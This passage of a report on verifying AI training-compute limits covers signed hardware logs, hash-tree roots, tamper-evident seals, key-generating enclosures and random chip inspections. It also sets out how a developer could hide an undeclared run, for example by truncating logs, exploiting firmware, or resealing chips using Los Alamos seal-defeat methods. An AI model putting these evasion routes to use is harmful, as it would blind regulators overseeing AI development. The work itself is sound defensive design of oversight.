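A snapshot also captures only the training done before it was taken. A snapshot from day 60 of the hidden run would reveal a model trained with about 4 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. Shavit's calculations therefore cover runs of at least twice the threshold. A regulator that wants to catch smaller violations has to set its monitoring target below the legal limit.

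Researchers have since developed related checks, mainly to verify scientific claims about how a model was trained. In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer records a hash covering its checkpoints before a random draw decides which segments a checker will repeat, so the trainer cannot prepare only those segments. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) records every training step and repeats a random few. On a model with 2 billion parameters, this increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. Shavit expects developers to accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one. The practical version of the method also assumes that the trainer cannot alter or imitate a disguised program running on its own machine, which is a strong assumption when the developer has a strong motive to cheat.

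These methods start from a declared run. To discover an undeclared run, the regulator still needs the hashes from the chips and needs to know that none are missing.

### Linking, numbering and signing the entries

If the log were an ordinary file, the developer could simply delete the 290,000 hashes. A hash chain makes deletions easier to notice. Each new entry goes into a running hash, as in the measurement register:

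Y_j = H(Y_{j−1} || entry j).

The chip stores Y_j with entry j. If the developer alters an entry, removes one from the middle or swaps two, the stored values no longer match the entries. However, anyone can apply the formula, so the developer could recalculate the rest of the chain after making a change. The developer could also cut entries off the end (truncation), because the first seven links of a ten-link chain still form a valid chain.

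A counter reveals when entries have been cut from the end of a log. O'Gara and colleagues describe monotonic counters, which can only go up and, unlike Caliptra's registers, keep their value when the power is off. If each entry takes the next number and the chip's counter stands at 10, a log with seven entries is missing three. The permanent memory that would hold the count is slow and wears out with use. This hardly matters for a snapshot every ten days, but it prevents a chip from saving a new total after every arithmetic operation. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the total about once an hour, with a capacitor that supplies enough power for a final save if the electricity fails.

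To stop the developer from recalculating the chain, the chip signs each link with a secret key. But if the key never changes, a developer that extracts it in June can rewrite everything since January. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, dealt with this by replacing the key after every entry. One of their examples was an electronic wallet that a customer carries but whose secrets belong to a bank. They expected its physical protection to fail occasionally and wanted the log to survive, so that the bank would notice at the next inspection. After writing entry j with key A_j, the device calculates

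A_{j+1} = H(A_j)

and destroys A_j. Nobody can run the hash backwards, so a thief who takes A_11 after the tenth entry cannot recover the earlier keys and cannot forge replacements for the first ten entries. The bank knows the starting key, A_0, and can calculate all the others to check the log. The cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee were the first to define this property, known as forward security.

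In this scheme the bank and the wallet share a starting secret. If a regulator and a chip shared a secret this way, the developer could claim in court that the regulator had forged log entries. Later designs replace the shared secret with public-key signatures, so the regulator can check entries but cannot write them.

Forward security protects only what the chip wrote before the attacker took control. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that the attacker can make the device write anything after that. If the developer starts a run in January and decides in May to hide it, the developer can't rewrite the first four months of log entries because the chip has destroyed the keys for them. But forward security protects none of the run's entries if the developer took over the logging before the run began.

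### A copy outside the developer's reach

Cryptography cannot stop a developer from erasing a disk, but it can ensure that somebody notices later, as long as the regulator has something to compare with the log. The regulator does not need a full copy of the log for this.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a log designed for a case in which the party keeping it is completely untrusted. The log uses a tree of hashes. The computer hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, called the root, remains. Changing any entry changes every hash above it, including the root, as transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains. The developer gives the root to the regulator and keeps the entries.

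Suppose a log has eight entries and the regulator asks for proof that it contains entry 3. The developer supplies entry 3, the hash of entry 4, the hash covering entries 1 and 2, and the hash covering entries 5 to 8. The regulator combines them and checks that the result equals the root. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. If all 100,000 chips took snapshots for 145 days, the log would have about 1.45 million entries, and a proof for any entry would need 21 hashes, or about a kilobyte. In a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach needed 3 KB for a proof that might take 800 MB with a hash chain.

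The developer can also prove that today's log contains everything in last week's, unchanged and in the same order. It could not do this if it had gone back to an old version and continued from there. If it had shown two inspectors different logs and they compared roots, it could not reconcile the two.

In a small example that shows how much the outside copy adds, one chip has made ten entries, the regulator holds a root covering all ten, and the developer removes three. The auditor receives only the file and cannot read the chip's counter.

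| What the developer does | What the auditor sees without the root | What the auditor sees with the root |
|---|---|---|
| Removes entries 6 to 8 and leaves the rest alone | The numbers jump from 5 to 9, and entry 9 does not link to entry 5 | The same break, and a log that does not match the root |
| Removes entries 6 to 8, then renumbers and re-signs the last two with keys it has held since entry 5 | A flawless log of seven entries | A log of seven entries where the root covers ten |
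| Removes entries 8 to 10 | A flawless log of seven entries | A log of seven entries where the root covers ten |

The root shows the auditor that three entries are missing but not what they contained. If the latest root covered only the first five entries, both flawless logs would pass, because no record outside the developer's control would show that the chip had made more than seven entries.

The developer therefore has to lodge roots often. Schneier and Kelsey recommend matching the frequency to how soon the designer expects an attacker to take over. Shavit's server, which must acknowledge each hash before the chip resumes work, leaves almost no gap, but it requires a connection to the outside. Some developers want to keep their most sensitive data centres off the internet entirely, but they could still lodge a root every day. A root is short enough to carry out of the building on paper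 or, as Schneier and Kelsey suggested for a similar value, to read over the telephone.

Schneier and Kelsey also proposed that machines record the latest link in one another's chains. In the example, if the developer rewrote a log on any of the 20,000 tampered chips, some of the 80,000 untampered chips would have a record that contradicted it, and the developer would have to tamper with those chips too.

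Even then, the keeper of a log can safely change any entry it knows nobody will audit, as Crosby and Wallach point out.

### What a perfect log can leave out

A signed log entry can still be false, and a signature cannot show that the chip logged every event. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a dishonest participant could insert garbage, and their design only ensures that any later change to it can be detected. O'Gara and colleagues similarly note that the output of secure signing hardware is worthless if someone has corrupted the input.

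On the 20,000 chips, the developer might exploit a firmware flaw so that the snapshots capture a small, declared model instead of the hidden one. The chips would still number and sign every hash correctly, and every transcript would pass verification, so the log would show no trace of the false snapshots. The developer might also interfere with a chip's clock so that five months of work appeared to take five weeks, but the regulator could detect this by recording when each root arrived.

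Evidence from outside the log can help, and Petrie and Aarne recommend combining several sources so that a cheat has to falsify all of them consistently. They consider power use difficult to fake without physical changes. If each chip drew 700 watts, the hidden run would use 14 megawatts. The building's electricity meter would expose logs that recorded idle chips, but not logs that recorded a climate simulation. Ansari notes that power use alone cannot distinguish training from other heavy computing, and that no published study has measured how often such monitoring raises false alarms.

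### Gaps with innocent causes

If each chip takes a snapshot once every ten days on average, 5% of chips, or about 1,000 of the 20,000, would have none in a given month even if they ran continuously. The log therefore also needs regular entries, perhaps hourly, that record the counters and show that the chip was on. If those entries are missing, the chip was off, broken or prevented from logging.

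Large training runs are often interrupted. Meta reported 466 interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model, or one every 2.8 hours. At that rate, a 145-day run would have about 1,250. Many interruptions would leave no gap in the log, because the chips can stay on while engineers restart the job. But staff also switch machines off for repairs and replace failed chips, and each replacement ends one log and starts another.

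A rule can require developers to explain gaps in the log rather than punish every gap. Schneier and Kelsey's design offers a limited precedent. If the device cannot complete its start-up exchange with the trusted machine, it closes the log with an entry giving the time and the reason. For AI chips, the firmware could record each restart along with the last entry number before the power went off. The developer would then have a few days to report the cause and would have to keep the failed part or the repair record. An inspector could compare these explanations with the manufacturer's records. The law could treat an unexplained gap as a violation in itself, because otherwise a developer could escape a serious charge by losing the evidence.

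The total time missing from the logs matters more than the number of gaps. Suppose faults leave 1% of the fleet, or 1,000 chips, not logging at any moment. A developer that did all its hidden training on that many chips would need about eight years to reach 10^26 operations. To finish in 145 days, it would need 20 times as many chips not logging as its honest competitors have. A regulator that knew the usual failure rates could investigate any firm that far exceeded them.

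### Keeping trade secrets out of the log

Developers will worry about what a log reveals. O'Gara and colleagues warn that leaks could help competitors catch up, and that even the fear of leaks could make developers race harder. Hashing removes much of this risk because nobody can reconstruct a model's weights from the hash of a shard. It gives less protection to facts an outsider could guess. If the log contained a hash of the number of layers in a model, a reader could hash every plausible number and see which one matched. Adding a long random value before hashing prevents this.

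Checking a transcript requires the real weights and data. Shavit proposes doing this on a small cluster of chips that both sides trust, with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The developer loads its files, and the cluster confirms that they match the hashes the regulator already has, then repeats the chosen training steps. The regulator learns only whether the transcript passed. The developer has to keep its checkpoints until then, and each may take up terabytes. *SciCheck* reduces the storage needed by choosing segments to check throughout the run, so the developer can soon delete the checkpoints that aren't needed for those segments.

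Petrie and Aarne suggest two other ways to limit disclosure. The developer could keep the logs on site, like an aircraft's flight recorder, and open them only after an incident. This suits accident investigations better than a reporting rule, because a hidden run may not cause an incident. Alternatively, the developer could release the logs after a delay, once the secrets in them have lost their value. That would work for a reporting rule if the developer still lodged the roots immediately, since otherwise it could use the delay to rewrite the logs.

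A competitor could use even a log of hashes and counters to see when the chips were busy and for how long, and so infer that a large run had begun. Schneier and Kelsey encrypt every entry with its own key, and the trusted machine gives each reader only the keys for the types of entry that reader is allowed to see. An inspector looking for gaps could then read the hourly entries without learning anything about the snapshots.

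## Seals and tamper-evident enclosures

A signed log protects its entries from later changes, but someone who opens the server may be able to tamper with the hardware that writes and signs them, or steal its signing keys, as researchers did in 2025. Johnston and Garcia argue in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* that physical tampering is often the weak link in protecting digital data. The intruder usually doesn't need to understand the encryption, and engineers skilled in computer security may have little experience of physical security.

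A regulator therefore needs to know whether anyone has opened the hardware since a trusted inspector last checked it. A seal can show this without keeping anyone out. Johnston (2006), in *Tamper-Indicating Seals*, objects to calling seals "tamper-resistant", since a seal that nobody could break would keep no evidence of tampering.

### What inspectors record and compare

Johnston estimates that more than 5,000 types of modern seal exist. The main types that could protect a server differ in what the inspector has to compare.

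| Type | Recorded at fitting | Compared later | Sign of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adhesive film or label | Serial number | The number and the condition of the film | Tearing, distortion or a wrong number |
| Wire loop or metal strap | Serial number | The number and the condition of the loop | A cut, damaged or missing loop, or a wrong number |
| Passive fibre-optic loop | Photograph of the end of the fibre bundle | A new photograph | The two pictures differ |
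| Electronic fibre-optic loop | The seal's identity | The seal's own record of its light pulses | A pulse that did not complete the loop |
| Enclosure that generates a key | Data that help the enclosure rebuild its key | Whether it still produces that key | A wrong key or none |

A serial number alone is weak protection, because an intruder can break the seal and fit another with the same number. A random pattern is much harder to copy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has long used small metal seals with random scratches on the inside. It photographs the scratches before it issues a seal and checks them against the photographs when an inspector brings the seal back.

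Nuclear inspectors seal containers between visits so that, if a seal is intact when they return, they don't have to measure everything inside again. Johnston shows wire loops, fibre-optic seals and electronic seals in nuclear use, and reports that Russia's safeguards programme still used some wax seals in 2006. Petrie and Aarne think that nuclear inspectors' seals and round-the-clock cameras would be fairly simple to adapt to AI chips, partly because data centres usually have cameras already. But the developer controls those cameras, so the regulator would also have to protect the recordings from tampering.

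### How seals performed at Los Alamos

The most extensive public tests of seals come from the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Its early study, *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, covered 79 designs, and Johnston and Garcia extended the work to 94. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002) then demonstrated 289 attacks on 198 additional seals in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*. The team defeated every seal in all three studies, using cheap methods available to almost anyone.

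By 2006 the team had studied 244 designs in detail and developed 393 attacks on them. Half of the designs protected critical, high-security applications, and 46 were in use somewhere for nuclear safeguards. Johnston (2006), in *New Research on Tamper-Indicting Seals*, explains that cutting a seal off did not count as defeating it, because an inspector would notice. The attacker had to remove the seal and then put it back, or fit a counterfeit, without the inspection revealing it. One practised person worked alone with simple tools, and the results for the fastest attack on each design were:

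| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out the attack | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of attacking another seal of the same design | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

Expensive seals were hardly better. Each extra dollar in a seal's price added an average of 0.3 seconds to the time an attacker needed to defeat it. In practice, electronic seals did no better than cheap mechanical ones, partly because inspectors trusted the electronic reader even when the seal had obvious physical damage.

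The evidence that inspectors would have missed these attacks is uneven. The team confirmed 7% of the 393 attacks, or about 28, in blind or double-blind tests with the seals' actual users or inspectors, and another 7% in informal tests. For 52%, the team demonstrated or described the attack and the users agreed that it would work. For the remaining 34%, it had no users to ask and relied on its own experience. The exact totals are therefore somewhat uncertain, but misjudgment by the team is unlikely to account for so many quick defeats across so many designs.

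Suppose the developer in the running example has to defeat a separate seal on each of its 20,000 chips. At the average time per seal, this would take 467 hours and cost about $12,400 in supplies. Opening and altering the chips would take 40,000 hours at the two hours each assumed earlier, so the seals add only about 1% to the work. An ordinary seal with an ordinary inspection would barely slow the developer down, and the regulator would be falsely reassured.

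Los Alamos National Laboratory cautioned that defeating one seal does not mean a whole security programme has failed. A firm that reseals thousands of servers still has to keep its staff quiet and avoid the cameras. Petrie and Aarne accept that some older seals can be broken, and they too rely on the difficulty of resealing so many servers undetected. The Los Alamos figures suggest that most of this difficulty would come from the people, the cameras and the work on the hardware, and very little from the seals.

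### What inspectors need to know

Johnston found simple and inexpensive countermeasures for 60% of the attacks, and feasible but harder ones for another 27%. Some countermeasures required small changes to the seal, but more often users had to install or inspect it differently. Johnston and colleagues had complained in 2002 that users almost never made such changes.

Training was a large part of the problem. In Johnston's view, inspectors have to understand the weaknesses of the particular seal they use and look for the most likely attacks. They need practice and several examples of attacked seals. Few organisations want to pay for this, even for high-security uses, and manufacturers are reluctant to explain how to spot an attack because doing so would publicise their product's flaws.

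Johnston's team also gave 72 tamper-detection specialists at a conference a set of food and drug packages, some of which an undergraduate had opened and reclosed with everyday tools. The specialists did no better than guessing. The result suggests that general expertise is a poor substitute for knowing what a particular product looks like after an attack, although the test used consumer packaging rather than security seals.

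In another experiment, the team copied clay seal impressions like those used in ancient Mesopotamia. Volunteers misjudged nearly a third of the impressions and called too many of them fake. The counterfeits were 7.5% to 9.5% smaller than the originals, a difference that is easy to miss without an original beside them. Modern inspectors rarely carry a genuine seal for comparison, so giving them one would be a cheap improvement.

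Makers can be much more optimistic about their seals. Microtrace, which sells adhesive seals for cryptographic equipment, states that an inspector can confirm tampering by eye without special tools or training. That may be true if somebody has simply peeled off the label, but the Los Alamos attackers were trying to leave a seal that looked intact.

Replica servers are another way to exploit a hurried inspection. US prosecutors recently alleged that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle AI chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how the alleged scheme used non-working replicas, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for servers that had already left. It advises inspectors to check labels for tampering and to make sure that the equipment works. Inspectors should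 check both the seal and the response to an attestation challenge, because a seal identifies only the box and a replica could not respond to the challenge.

### Seals that erase information

According to Johnston, ordinary seals are weak because they must store the evidence of an intrusion until an inspector arrives, perhaps months later. Even if a seal detects the intrusion, the intruder can hide the damage, erase the record or replace the seal before the inspection.

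The team's alternative was a seal that starts with secret information showing that nobody has opened the container. If the seal detects an opening, it immediately erases the information. The intruder then has no sign of tampering to hide and would have to restore the erased secret. If the secret is four bytes long, the chance of guessing it is about one in 4.3 billion. Johnston calls this "anti-evidence".

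One prototype, the Time Trap, sits inside the container and was built with less than $8 of parts. When someone opens the container, the device displays the time and a code calculated from that time and a secret key, then erases the key. The container's owner also knows the key, so they can calculate the correct code for the time of an authorised opening. An intruder who opened the container earlier cannot calculate that code because the device has already erased the key. The signed logs described earlier protect old entries in much the same way, by destroying the keys used to sign them.

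Inspectors also have to report the code to headquarters, which makes it hard to skip the check and claim to have done it. This would be useful in a data centre with 12,500 servers, where an inspector might be tempted to sign off the last few rows without checking them. The Los Alamos team built nearly two dozen prototypes of this kind, but it was judging its own designs, and they would need the same hostile testing that it gave other teams' designs.

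### Enclosures that generate a key

An enclosure can apply the same principle to its entire wall. Makers of cryptographic modules, small devices that hold banks' and governments' secret keys, have long wrapped the modules in a mesh of fine conductive tracks. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019) describes an IBM module whose mesh has four layers, with tracks at most 0.3 millimetres apart in the most sensitive layer. Drilling through the mesh is likely to break a track, and a monitoring circuit then erases the keys.

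The tamper-detection circuit has to work even when the module is unplugged, so it needs a battery from the day it leaves the factory. Cold or heat in transit can cause a false alarm, so suppliers tend to ship these modules quickly, in insulated boxes with gel packs. If the battery runs out, the keys are lost and nobody can be sure the module is still intact. Obermaier and Immler (2018), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures*, add that a circuit designed to save battery power cannot measure very sensitively. They recommend enclosures that need no battery because the wall itself supplies the key.

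Such an enclosure uses a physical unclonable function (PUF), which turns tiny, random manufacturing differences into a fingerprint. In the design by Immler and colleagues, a circuit under the cover measures the capacitance (ability to hold electric charge) between tracks in the cover. The measurements differ between covers, and the circuit derives a secret key from them each time the power comes on. The device does not store the key while it is off.

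As a simplified example, suppose the circuit reads four values, 43, 59, 12 and 77, and uses their tens digits, 4, 5, 1 and 7, to make the key. A little warmth might push the 59 to 61 and change its digit from 5 to 6. To prevent this, the factory stores a correction that moves each reading to the middle of its range. The correction for 59 is −4, which gives 55, so a warm reading of 61 becomes 57 and the digit is still 5. The correction can be public because it would be the same for 19, 39 or 89.

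If a drill damages the tracks and the reading falls from 59 to 38, the corrected value is 34 and the digit becomes 3. The device hashes all the digits together, so a single wrong digit produces an unrelated key. The device can then no longer decrypt its data, even if the drilling happened while the power was off.

In the same example, a hole that moved the reading by only 4 would not change the key. Narrower ranges would make the hole detectable, but ordinary warmth might then destroy the key. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) calls this a dilemma, since the enclosure must be sensitive to attacks but tolerate changes in its environment. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) continues the theoretical work.

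Immler and colleagues built 115 covers with ordinary flexible circuit-board technology and tested them with physical attacks and environmental changes. They concluded that the results supported the design, but they considered only holes at least 0.3 millimetres wide and judged that removing the whole cover without badly damaging it would be impractical. The covers measured 14 centimetres on each side and were meant for small cryptographic devices, so the tests provide little evidence of how such covers would perform on a hot server full of AI chips.

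The enclosure would appeal to a regulator mainly because it could be checked remotely. Petrie and Aarne explain that an attacker could not sign attestation reports without the enclosure's key. A regulator could therefore challenge all 100,000 chips and send inspectors only to those that failed to respond. It would still have to determine whether each failure was caused by drilling, hot weather or an ageing circuit.

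The attacker might instead try to read the key while the chip is using it, when the key travels along wires and sits in registers inside the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne suggest arranging the hardware so that nobody can reach those wires without first breaking the part of the enclosure that generates the key.

### What the FIPS 140 levels require

Buyers of cryptographic modules can rely on a certification programme run by the US and Canadian governments instead of judging these enclosures themselves. The programme is based on a standard called FIPS 140, which has four levels. The current version, FIPS 140-3, took effect in 2019 and takes its requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* schedules all certificates under the older FIPS 140-2 to move to a historical list in September 2026, although agencies may keep using those modules in existing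 systems.

Summaries by the testing company atsec, one from 2019 and another from 2024, give the main physical requirements:

| Level | Main physical requirements | Evidence or response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components | Neither |
| 2 | Opaque covering and tamper evidence | Evidence |
| 3 | Strong enclosure or coating, detection and response for covers and doors, and a unique identity for each tamper-evident seal | Both |
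| 4 | A complete envelope that detects and responds to tampering, with protection against extreme conditions and induced faults | Response |

Under FIPS 140-2, a lock could replace tamper evidence at Level 2, according to a summary by the equipment maker Utimaco (2021). Levels 3 and 4 also cover abnormal temperatures and voltages, which an attacker can use to make a circuit misbehave. At Level 3 the maker can either build in protection or have the module tested under those conditions, while Level 4 requires the protection.

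NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2001), the text of FIPS 140-2, states that the main goal is to make any attack cost more than the attacker could gain from it. That goal is tamper resistance, so Level 2 of the standard does not match the purpose of a regulator that wants only tamper evidence. The standard also makes the module's operator responsible for ensuring that the security is sufficient, which does not work when the operator is the developer under inspection.

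A regulator could learn something from a FIPS certificate about how well an enclosure is built, but it would need its own rules about who fits and inspects the seals and who holds the spares. NIST warns that conformity with the standard does not guarantee that a module is secure.

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with a Level 4 rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. The makers publish little about how the protection works, so outsiders have limited ability to judge it. Petrie and Aarne think AI chips could borrow from these designs if engineers could adapt them to the chips' size and heat. In 2025, O'Gara and colleagues still listed robust tamper protection as an open challenge for AI hardware.

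### Where to put the enclosure

An AI chip sits on a circuit board inside a server tray, and the trays slide into a rack. A regulator could seal any of these, or the whole room.

A barrier around the chip itself leaves an intruder the fewest openings. Petrie and Aarne expect that tampering with the logic inside would probably require advanced tools such as a focused ion beam, which can cut and rewire microscopic circuits. The manufacturer could also add the barrier before anyone else handled the chip. However, the attacks that broke NVIDIA's attestation in 2025 targeted the memory of the server's main processor, which this barrier would not cover. Sealing the server tray would cover both the chip and that memory.

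Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they do not have to fit closely around a particular chip and can follow the standard dimensions of trays and racks. But they have more surface to protect, and an intruder who gets through reaches more chips at once. Petrie and Aarne favour combining layers, so that an outer enclosure makes it harder to bring tools near the inner one.

Heat makes all of this harder. Petrie and Aarne put NVIDIA's B200 chip at up to 1,200 watts, so a tray of eight gives off up to 9.6 kilowatts. The IBM module that Immler and colleagues describe operates only between 10 and 35 °C. A mesh that worked well around a small module might constantly raise false alarms beside a chip that heats and cools with every job.

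A barrier between the chip and its cooling plate has to be very thin and conduct heat well. A barrier around both has to let heat escape. In an air-cooled server, this requires openings, which an intruder could also use. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metal foam that blocks any straight path, and using radio signals to detect changes in the foam's shape. The prototype radio sensor they cite had been tested only against metal probes.

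Liquid cooling is easier to enclose because the pipes need only small openings. Alternatively, the liquid could circulate entirely inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall, so no pipe crosses the barrier. A leak or failed pump inside would then be a reason to break the seal.

### Repairs that break the seal

Petrie and Aarne would prefer never to reopen an enclosure, but AI hardware fails too often for a regulator to count on that. Suppose, for illustration, that each chip has a 5% chance of needing a repair in a given year. The chance that an enclosure with n chips needs opening at least once is

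1 − 0.95^n.

For the developer's 100,000 chips, this gives:

| What the seal encloses | Number of enclosures | Chance of at least one repair in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | 100,000 | 5% |
| A tray of 8 | 12,500 | 34% |
| A rack of 72 | About 1,390 | 98% |

If each tray were sealed, technicians making honest repairs would open about a third of the trays in a year. This would expose about 34,000 chips, more than the 20,000 the developer needs for its hidden run. A technician replacing one faulty chip could tamper with the other seven in the tray, and the repair would explain the broken seal. Sealing a whole room would be even less useful, because repairs alone would break the seal about 14 times a day.

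One solution is to put spare chips inside the enclosure and leave the broken ones where they are. With a ninth chip in each tray, the chance of having too few working chips at some point in the year falls from 34% to 7%. In a rack with 80 chips, of which 72 have to work, the chance is about 2%. Spares are more effective in a large enclosure because the whole rack can share them. Petrie and Aarne note that this depends on how the chips are connected. Using spares is simpler in NVIDIA's 72-chip racks, where the chips communicate through central switches, than in the grid that Google uses for its processors, where one failed chip disrupts the routes around it.

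The spares would add 11% to 13% to the number of chips. As a rough guide, Petrie and Aarne consider a regulatory requirement a significant burden once it raises costs by 5%, so developers would probably object. Spare chips also don't help when cables, power supplies or pumps fail.

The other solution is to control the repairs. Johnston warns that an intruder who obtains seals before they are fitted can build in a weakness, and that counterfeiters can use parts from carelessly discarded seals. The developer's staff should therefore not store new seals or dispose of old ones. An independent technician could inspect the old seal, watch the repair, run an attestation check on every chip in the tray and fit a new seal with its own photograph on file. A small resident team could handle the fleet's repairs, which number about 14 a day, but the developer should not be able to choose the team's members.

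## Inspecting a sample of chips

No regulator has the staff to check the seals and logs of 100,000 chips, but it can check a small random sample. A large hidden run uses so many chips that the sample will probably include at least one of them. Shavit's inspections rely on this, because one chip that recorded the run or shows signs of tampering is enough to alert the regulator.

### Carrying out an inspection

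The regulator starts with a list of the serial numbers of all the developer's chips and draws some at random. Neither side should have to trust the other to make the draw. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, propose a method for auditing private data that would also work for serial numbers. The owner first submits hashes of every item on the list to several independent servers. A public random number generated afterwards determines the sample. A network of computers that no single member controls publishes a new number every three seconds, so anyone can later check that the draw was fair.

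The developer must not be able to draw the sample more than once. Karamuk and colleagues describe an audit that checks a tenth of 1,000 items, ten of which are bad. The owner escapes detection 35% of the time, or 88% if it can secretly make five draws and keep the best. If a public random number selects the chips, the developer also learns which ones were chosen as soon as the inspectors do, so the inspectors should be in the building before the draw.

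The next step is to locate the chips. Avellar and Grunewald set out a detailed procedure for checking compliance with a different rule, which requires exported chips to stay where the US government allowed them to go. A chip that reports falsely from the right building would satisfy that rule, but much of the procedure still applies. Before the visit, the company sends an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, delivery records and the names of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. The names are worth checking because, in the alleged Super Micro smuggling scheme, one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection.

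Another of their proposals is less suitable for detecting tampering. The government would pick serial numbers at random and require the owner to send those chips to a nearby embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. A chip that arrives on time was probably already in the country. But a developer that had altered the chip would have a day or two to restore it or hide the damage, and the running example allows only two hours to alter a chip. Shavit would also let developers send chips to a neutral site, because some would rather not admit inspectors to their data centres. To detect tampering this way, an inspector would have to take charge of the server immediately after the chips were selected.

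The inspector then checks each chip's identity. Shavit proposes comparing its serial number with the one requested, which also helps to show that the developer has not secretly resold the chip. A forger could copy the number, so Avellar and Grunewald treat this check as a quick screen before an attestation challenge.

Next, the inspector copies the log, so that the regulator can check it against its stored roots and the developer's training transcripts.

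The physical examination covers the seal and the logging hardware. The inspector should photograph the seal before anyone moves the server, since moving it could cause damage that the developer might later blame on the inspection. For critical hardware, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) recommends X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests before first use and periodically afterwards. These tests could reveal changes that a visual check would miss, but they are too slow for every chip in a large sample.

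Some chips in the sample may be missing because they have been replaced. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 NVIDIA GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, the developer in the running example would replace about 450 chips a year, and a sample of 38 would have roughly a one-in-six chance of including at least one of them. An honest firm will therefore sometimes have to explain a missing chip. But a firm that sees an altered chip in the sample also has a strong reason to claim that the chip recently broke.

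The regulator can prevent this by requiring firms to report losses when they happen. A proposal published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on technology and China, would make sellers register each chip and notify the government if it is resold, lost or destroyed. A rule for developers could also require them to hand over broken chips. In Karamuk and colleagues' protocol, an item the owner cannot produce counts as a failure. The regulator could treat a missing chip the same way unless the firm had reported the loss before the draw. Scrapping all 20,000 altered chips would not help the developer, because about eight in a sample of 38 would then be missing.

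### The chance of finding an altered chip

Suppose the developer owns N chips and has altered m of them. An inspector who picks one at random has a chance of m/N of picking an altered chip. If the inspector recognises tampering with probability q, the chance that this inspection reveals it is qm/N, and the chance that it does not is 1 − qm/N. For all n inspections to miss it, each must miss it in turn, which has a probability of (1 − qm/N)^n. The chance of catching at least one altered chip is therefore

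1 − (1 − qm/N)^n.

In the running example, m/N is 0.2. If inspectors always recognise tampering, q is 1, and 11 inspections give

1 − 0.8^11 = 91%.

If they recognise only 30% of altered chips, each inspection has a 6% chance of success, and 38 inspections give

1 − 0.94^38 = 90%.

The formula is slightly pessimistic because it assumes that inspectors could pick the same chip twice. The difference is negligible for small samples from a large fleet. Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the IAEA uses a similar approximation to decide how many nuclear items to check. According to *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021), the agency's main measure of effectiveness is also the chance of finding at least one defective item if a country has diverted enough material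 to matter.

Inspectors in other fields also allow for imperfect recognition. The international standard for checking plant shipments for pests, the IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), calls q the "efficacy of detection" and gives 80% as an example. It warns against assuming 100%, because some infections produce no symptoms and inspectors make mistakes.

The number of altered chips has a large effect on how many inspections are needed for a 90% chance of success:

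| Altered chips out of 100,000 | Inspections if q = 1 | Inspections if q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 11 | 38 |
| 5,000 | 45 | 153 |
| 1,000 | 230 | 767 |
| 50 | About 4,600 | About 15,300 |

Seals can be useful even though the Los Alamos team defeated so many of them, because inspectors need to recognise only one altered chip in the sample to catch the developer. If they recognised just 1% of the altered chips they examined, inspecting about 1,150 chips would still give them a 90% chance of catching a developer that had altered 20,000. Petrie and Aarne's view that tampering with a large fraction of a data centre's chips would be difficult to hide is therefore plausible even with poor seals, as long as inspectors have some chance of recognising an altered chip.

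The regulator has to inspect more chips when the fleet is larger. The hidden run still needs 20,000 chips, but these make up only 2% of a fleet of a million, so the regulator needs 114 inspections instead of 11, even if inspectors recognize every one of these chips they examine.

The developer might instead use fewer chips for longer. About 8,000 chips could finish the hidden run in a year. Each inspection would be less likely to pick one of them, but the regulator would carry out more inspections before the run ended. At the same rate of 11 every 145 days, it would carry out about 28 in the year and have a 90% chance of catching the developer, compared with 91% for the shorter run. Across a wide range of cases, Shavit found that stretching out a run never reduced the chance of detection by more than 5%.

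### When more inspections do not help

The formula assumes that each inspection of an altered chip has an independent chance of detecting the alteration. That is reasonable if inspectors miss altered chips because they are tired, the light is poor or the developer's staff altered some chips more neatly than others. But the developer may have used the same method on all 20,000 chips, and the inspectors' test may be unable to detect it. In that case q is zero for every chip, and so is the chance of detection, even if the inspectors check the entire fleet. For example, an inspection of seals would miss an attack that exploits a firmware flaw and leaves the enclosure untouched.

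The regulator usually won't know which situation it is in. A q of 0.3 might mean that inspectors notice three altered chips in ten whatever the method. It might also mean a 30% chance that the developer chose a method they can detect, in which case they recognise every altered chip or none. The two meanings give very different results:

| Inspections | Each inspection has a separate 30% chance | A 30% chance that the method is visible at all |
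|---|---|---|
| 11 | 49% | 27% |
| 38 | 90% | 30% |
| 200 | Over 99.9% | 30% |

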